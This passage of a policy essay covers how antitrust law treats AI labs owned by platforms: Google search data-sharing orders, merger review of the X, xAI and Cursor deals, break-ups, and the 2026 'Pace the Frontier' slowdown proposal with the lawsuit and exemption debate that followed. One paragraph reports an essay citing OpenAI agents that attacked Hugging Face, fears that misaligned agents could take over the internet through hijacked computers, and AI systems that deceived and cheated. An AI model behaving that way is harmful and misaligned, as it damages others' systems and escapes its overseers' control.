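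American rivals are further from receiving user data, so there is more time to test the safeguards. Google (2025) argued that letting recipients sell or share the data would violate users' privacy and security. Mehta largely agreed, because he expected the data to remain highly sensitive even after anonymisation. Recipients can't pass the data on without permission from the Technical Committee or the court. The people choosing the safeguards could still repeat Google's European mistake by filtering out queries that few people have typed, which would again remove most of what rivals need.

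### The European ban on training general-purpose models

European recipients can use the data to improve their search technology, including the part of a chatbot that finds web pages to base its answers on, but they can't use it to train a general-purpose AI model. For example, OpenAI could train a separate model to choose which pages ChatGPT reads, but could not train GPT itself on the data. ChatGPT might then find better pages, but the model that reads them and writes the answer would be no more capable than before.

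The order therefore doesn't narrow the gap in training data. Google can still choose to train Gemini on its own search records, subject to privacy law and its other duties under the Digital Markets Act, while a rival that receives a filtered copy can't train its models on it. The ban probably disadvantages rivals little in pretraining, since Google itself concluded that the logs weren't worth using there. It could disadvantage them more in post-training, where records of users' reactions are more useful.

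Most of the gap is in data other than search logs. The European decision gives rivals the addresses of pages that people saw or clicked on, but not permission to copy the pages, and it doesn't cover YouTube videos.

### Which of Google's advantages the orders reach

| Google's advantage | American order | European decision |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which pages exist | One list of addresses per company | Addresses people saw or clicked on, with daily updates |
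| Records of searches and clicks | At least two releases | Daily releases, at least seven days late |
| High-quality live results | Up to 40% of a rival's American queries in the first year | Not covered |
| Text from sites that block rivals | Not covered | Not covered |
| YouTube videos | Not covered | Not covered |
| Conversations with Gemini | Not covered | Not yet decided |
| Placement on phones | One-year limit on default deals | A separate decision opens more Android features to rival assistants by July 2027 |

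Mehta's American order is more useful to a lab that wants good search results immediately, and it restricts training less. The European order is better for a company that wants to keep improving its own search engine. Neither would do much to change which lab has the most capable model, because the missing data is mostly about what people search for, not how to reason or write code.

Mehta and the Commission seem to disagree about how much Google's AI gains from search data. Mehta found that Gemini had no clear lead in factual accuracy. The Commission wrote that Google's chatbots are better than ChatGPT, Claude and the French assistant Mistral Vibe at finding content on the web because of data from Google Search. Both could be right, since a chatbot can be good at finding pages and still answer incorrectly. If the Commission is right, sharing search data should help rivals most on rare and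 local questions, where a good answer depends on finding the right page.

By early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have received useful data under either order. Google's old European programme had produced one licensee with a small sample, and the new one had not started. In the United States, no company had publicly reported qualifying or receiving anything. The first practical test will probably come in Europe in 2027. If rival chatbots then improve on rare, local questions about European towns but not on similar questions about American ones, the shared data will be the most likely reason.

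## Mergers, break-ups and agreements to slow down

A data-sharing order leaves the platform and the lab under one owner. Competition authorities can go further by blocking a purchase or breaking up a company, but none has yet separated a frontier lab from a search engine or social network. Competition law also affects racing more directly, because it restricts agreements between labs, including agreements to slow down.

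### How merger review treats data

In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of most deals above about $130 million, then wait 30 days before closing. The agencies can extend the wait to investigate. Officials compare how much competition they expect with and without the deal. A lab and a social network rarely compete with each other, so the main concern is foreclosure, in which the merged company weakens rival labs by withholding the platform's data. Officials ask whether the company could do this and whether it would gain more from it than the platform would by itself.

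European officials have already considered data when reviewing several deals. In 2016 the European Commission examined whether Microsoft, after buying LinkedIn, could hurt rival makers of sales software by denying them LinkedIn's full database, which they might have used for machine learning. It decided that rivals could compete without the database. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the Commission required Google to keep Fitbit users' health data out of its advertising for at least ten years. A similar condition could keep a platform's posts out of model training, but officials would have to check what went into each training run.

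Regulators reviewing mergers depend on what companies tell them. Facebook told the European Commission in 2014 that it couldn't reliably match its users' accounts with those of WhatsApp, which it was buying. Two years later, Facebook began matching them. The Commission fined it €110 million but left the deal in place.

A lab can get data without merger review. An ordinary licence, such as Reddit's with Google, isn't an acquisition, and in the US, buyers of non-voting shares generally don't have to notify regulators. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for labs. Google and OpenAI, both customers of Scale, reportedly cut back their work with it soon after.

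The EU's Digital Markets Act closes part of this gap. It makes Google, Meta and other designated companies tell the Commission about any planned purchase, however small, of a digital service or a business that enables data collection. Owning X does not put SpaceX under this duty, because the Commission decided in 2024 that X was not an important enough route for businesses to reach customers.

### The three Musk deals

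No authority stopped xAI's purchase of X, SpaceX's purchase of xAI or SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. American merger filings are confidential, so officials may have reviewed a deal without the public knowing. The first two deals may not have required a filing, because American rules exempt deals between companies that the same person controls, usually by holding at least half the votes, and EU merger rules apply only when control changes hands.

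Cursor and SpaceX had different owners, so the $60 billion sale would normally have required an antitrust filing. The sale took effect less than three months after SpaceX used its right to buy Cursor. In-depth American antitrust investigations usually take most of a year, so the agencies probably either didn't open one or closed it quickly. They could have worried that SpaceX would steer Cursor's users toward Grok and keep their coding records from other labs. But Anthropic and OpenAI have popular coding tools of their own, which makes those harms less serious.

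Common control weakens the usual comparison because the owner could favour the lab before the merger too. Suppose one person controls both companies and receives a share a of the platform's profits and a share b of the lab's. Selling data to a rival lab earns the platform a fee F, while refusing earns the lab G in extra profit. Before a merger, refusing is better for the owner if

bG > aF

After the merger the owner has the same share of everything, so the condition becomes G > F. In the earlier example of a data licence, G was $120 million a year and F was $60 million:

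| Owner's share of the platform | Owner's share of the lab | Owner's gain from refusing | Owner's gain from selling | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | $0 | $30 million | Sell | Refuse |
| 50% | 20% | $24 million | $30 million | Sell | Refuse |
| 75% | 50% | $60 million | $45 million | Refuse | Refuse |

With these figures, the merger changes the decision only if the owner's share of the lab was less than half the owner's share of the platform. Otherwise the owner would have refused anyway, and an official comparing the situation before and after the deal would find no new harm.

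That comparison leaves out X's other shareholders. Before the merger, they could have objected if X had given up a fee to help xAI. Afterward, nobody had an interest in X's income separate from xAI's. Ten weeks after the merger, X barred developers from training frontier models on its posts. This fits the explanation, though Musk might have imposed the ban without the merger.

The American agencies had a chance to review Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, but he had no AI lab then. He founded xAI the next year, which didn't require a merger review. Officials therefore never had an obvious occasion to review the new combination of X and a frontier lab.

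### Why courts have refused to break up platforms

The American government asked the court to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, as part of the remedy in the search case. It pointed out that Chrome uses Google as its default search engine, and that searches through that default make up 20% of all searches in the United States. Judge Mehta refused, because the law requires stronger proof to break up a company than to ban a contract. The government had to show clearly that Google's illegal conduct had caused its dominance. The illegal contracts had contributed significantly, but so had better search results, investment and a well-known brand. After two trials, Mehta could not find that the contracts mattered enough to justify a sale. The government also hadn't shown that milder remedies would fail.

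Mehta also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" because Chrome isn't a separate business. It relies on Google for finance, staffing, security, user sign-in and data storage around the world, as well as for the private software connections that handle translation and updates. He doubted that a buyer could rebuild all this without making the browser worse.

As a fallback, the government proposed that Google be required to sell Android if competition in search had not grown substantially after five years, unless Google could show that owning Android wasn't a significant cause. Mehta rejected that too, because the government had never claimed that Google's ownership of Android harmed competition. He also refused to make Google report its investments. That request was left over from a demand, dropped in March 2025, that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

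The case over Google's advertising technology looked more promising for supporters of a break-up. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for software that sells advertising space on websites, and had tied one product to the other. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, which, unlike Chrome, was part of the violation. But in September 2026 the court refused to break up the business. Brinkema had worried at the closing arguments that a sale would take too long because appeals were sure to follow.

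The FTC lost its case against Meta for a different reason. It sued in 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had allowed in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist now and had not done so. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that people spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

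A case over a platform's AI data could fail in the same way. It might take five years to prove that exclusive access to posts gave a lab an unfair lead, and by then another lab could be ahead or the posts could be worth little.

Break-ups are easier when a deal is small and recent. Britain's competition authority made Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images it had bought in 2020, partly because Meta could have cut off rival social networks' access or demanded more of their users' data in return for it. Officials had kept the two businesses apart during the investigation, so Meta could sell Giphy in one piece in 2023. X and xAI, which merged in March 2025, might still be easier to separate than Google and DeepMind, but each year of shared engineering makes a split harder.

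### Whether to separate platforms from labs

An American court can order a break-up only to remedy a violation of the law, and owning both a platform and a lab isn't one. A general rule against owning both would need a new law. Congress passed a similar law for railways in 1906, barring them from carrying most goods they produced themselves so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a 2021 bill, would have applied a similar rule to the largest online platforms, but it never passed.

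Separating the platform from the lab would remove the motive to foreclose rivals, so regulators wouldn't have to watch for subtler tactics, such as giving rivals a slightly slower data feed. A separately owned platform could also refuse the lab's demands. An independent X, for example, would have had less reason to tolerate Grok's sexualised images.

But separation has drawbacks. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that integration can lower business costs and give customers a product whose parts work together, though it can also make them dependent on one company. Engineers who can see both the search index and the model can fix problems that two companies would have to negotiate over. A separated platform could also recreate the problem by selling its data exclusively to the highest bidder, so lawmakers would have to ban exclusive licences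 too. And separation wouldn't remove what a lab's models have already learned.

A break-up's effect on racing depends on what the two halves do next. If Google had to sell DeepMind and stay out of AI, the number of frontier labs would stay the same, but if it could start a new lab, there would be one more. In Gan's model of the race, a fourth lab makes catastrophe more likely. A separated lab would also lose its parent's advertising profits, so it might release models sooner to please investors. But Google, Meta and SpaceX were all behind Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. If their data helps them, taking away their exclusive use of it would give the leaders more room to be careful.

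These effects are uncertain, but a break-up would certainly be disruptive. Platform-owned labs haven't pulled ahead, and pretraining data is the easiest kind to replace, so the evidence so far doesn't justify a break-up as a way to equalise training data. The case for a break-up is stronger for live posts and access to users, which have poor substitutes. Even there, requiring a platform to offer rivals the same terms as its own lab would be quicker to impose and easier to reverse.

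### The proposal to slow down

Separation and data-sharing are meant to make competition between labs fairer, but in 2026 many people inside the labs argued that the competition itself had become the danger. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, wrote that the labs had to coordinate to survive.

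On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea of slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was now speeding up AI development. His second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now study systems that actually deceived and cheated.

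He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but labs would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm it.

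Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied the same day that they agreed. Two of the four labs belong to platform owners and two are independent, so labs of both kinds wanted to slow down, or at least wanted to appear to.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the public exchange on September 12 amounted to an agreement to improve AI more slowly than the companies would if they were competing, which gives customers less for their money. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With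 Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, a claim close to the argument for an AI slowdown.

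The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Companies may respond to each other's public statements, and American law protects joint efforts to persuade the government. The plaintiffs accept this and say they don't object to the labs asking for regulation or an exemption. Amodei's essay helps the defence because it presents coordination as something that would need government support. Altman's reply is less helpful because he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work. The plaintiffs could present this as a sign that the labs had already started.

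Harm will also be hard to prove, because customers could hardly have noticed a slowdown even if the labs did agree to one. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released more capable models by the end of November, and OpenAI said it shelved another because of its own safety tests.

Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation. Suppose an agreement to slow down made a subscription worth $1 less per month to 30 million people for a year. The loss would be $360 million, which American antitrust law triples to $1.08 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies in the agreement. A cautious lawyer would advise a lab not to discuss release dates with its rivals.

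No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026, which is normal for a class action less than three months old.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wrote that the government would not have to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had already tried something similar earlier in the year and, at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill, had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies.

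In response, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules while also asking for permission to agree on limits. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the labs as asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

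The case for an antitrust exemption follows from the models of racing. In Gan's model, a common pace makes catastrophe far less likely, but no lab acting alone would accept most of the delay this requires. In Choi and colleagues' model, an agreement to test can protect the public and raise both firms' profits. Competitors that all earn more after an agreement usually look like a cartel, but because a safety pact can have the same effect, antitrust officials can't tell from higher profits whether a pact serves safety or the companies.

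Critics doubt that the labs can be trusted with that power. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slowdown, which would benefit the leading company most.

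A slowdown can protect incumbents or hurt them, depending on its terms. If only the four largest labs slow down, the others can catch up. If the rules apply to everyone and compliance is expensive, newcomers suffer most. A team of evaluators that cost $20 million a year would be a trivial expense for Google but a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget.

Labs with closed data could also gain from a limit on training, because people would keep searching, posting and watching videos, and platforms would keep collecting material that their rivals couldn't get. A lab with less text than its rival can make up for it with a slightly larger model, but it couldn't if the pact capped model size. Independent labs with many users would also keep gathering data, so platform owners would not be the only ones with this advantage.

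Ownership also affects who needs an exemption to slow down. The ban covers agreements between separate companies, so a company that owned two labs could slow both without an exemption, while independent labs that agreed to do the same might violate antitrust law. Labs could avoid the ban by merging, but a merger of two leading labs would itself face review and would concentrate the technology further.

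### Safeguards and alternatives

Most antitrust specialists who have commented would prefer official guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous expert opinions from November, found almost no support for a special law. Several contributors suggested that labs describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would sue. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it when technology changes, while a statute may remain in force after it is no longer useful.

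A letter would set limits in advance, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued even if the department had approved. Congress could address this as it has for joint research since 1984, when it limited companies that register a project to paying actual damages rather than triple. That law doesn't cover agreements to restrict the members' other research, so Congress would have to amend it to protect a slowdown.

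Labs could also let an outside auditor decide when they should pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause related work if one model fails. In one version, a single auditor tests every lab's models, so the labs don't have to share their plans with each other. This would reduce the risk that safety talks lead to discussions of prices or customers. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on which test result should trigger a pause.

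The White House chose individual promises from companies, and on September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". A company can improve its own controls without an antitrust exemption, but the accord gives a lab that fears being overtaken no assurance that its rivals will wait.

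By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and pace the frontier as a whole. Companies that slow down because the law requires it aren't conspiring, so this would avoid most of the antitrust problem. The law would also apply to labs that never endorsed the September proposal.

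Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's position that complying with such a law should not protect a lab from lawsuits over harm it causes. He is less convinced by Anthropic's plan to lead by example, since staying ahead also pushes rivals to go faster, which is a reason to want a limit that binds Anthropic as well.

The details of a legal limit could still favour some labs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a scheme in which the government restricts labs according to how risky their systems are. Labs would then have a reason to adopt safer methods together, even ones ten times less efficient. But risk is partly a matter of judgement, so a hostile or incompetent government could misuse the scheme. A fixed limit on computing power is harder to manipulate, but it would make private data more valuable relative to computing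 power. Lawmakers could offset this by requiring platform owners to license training data to other labs on equal terms while the limit lasts.
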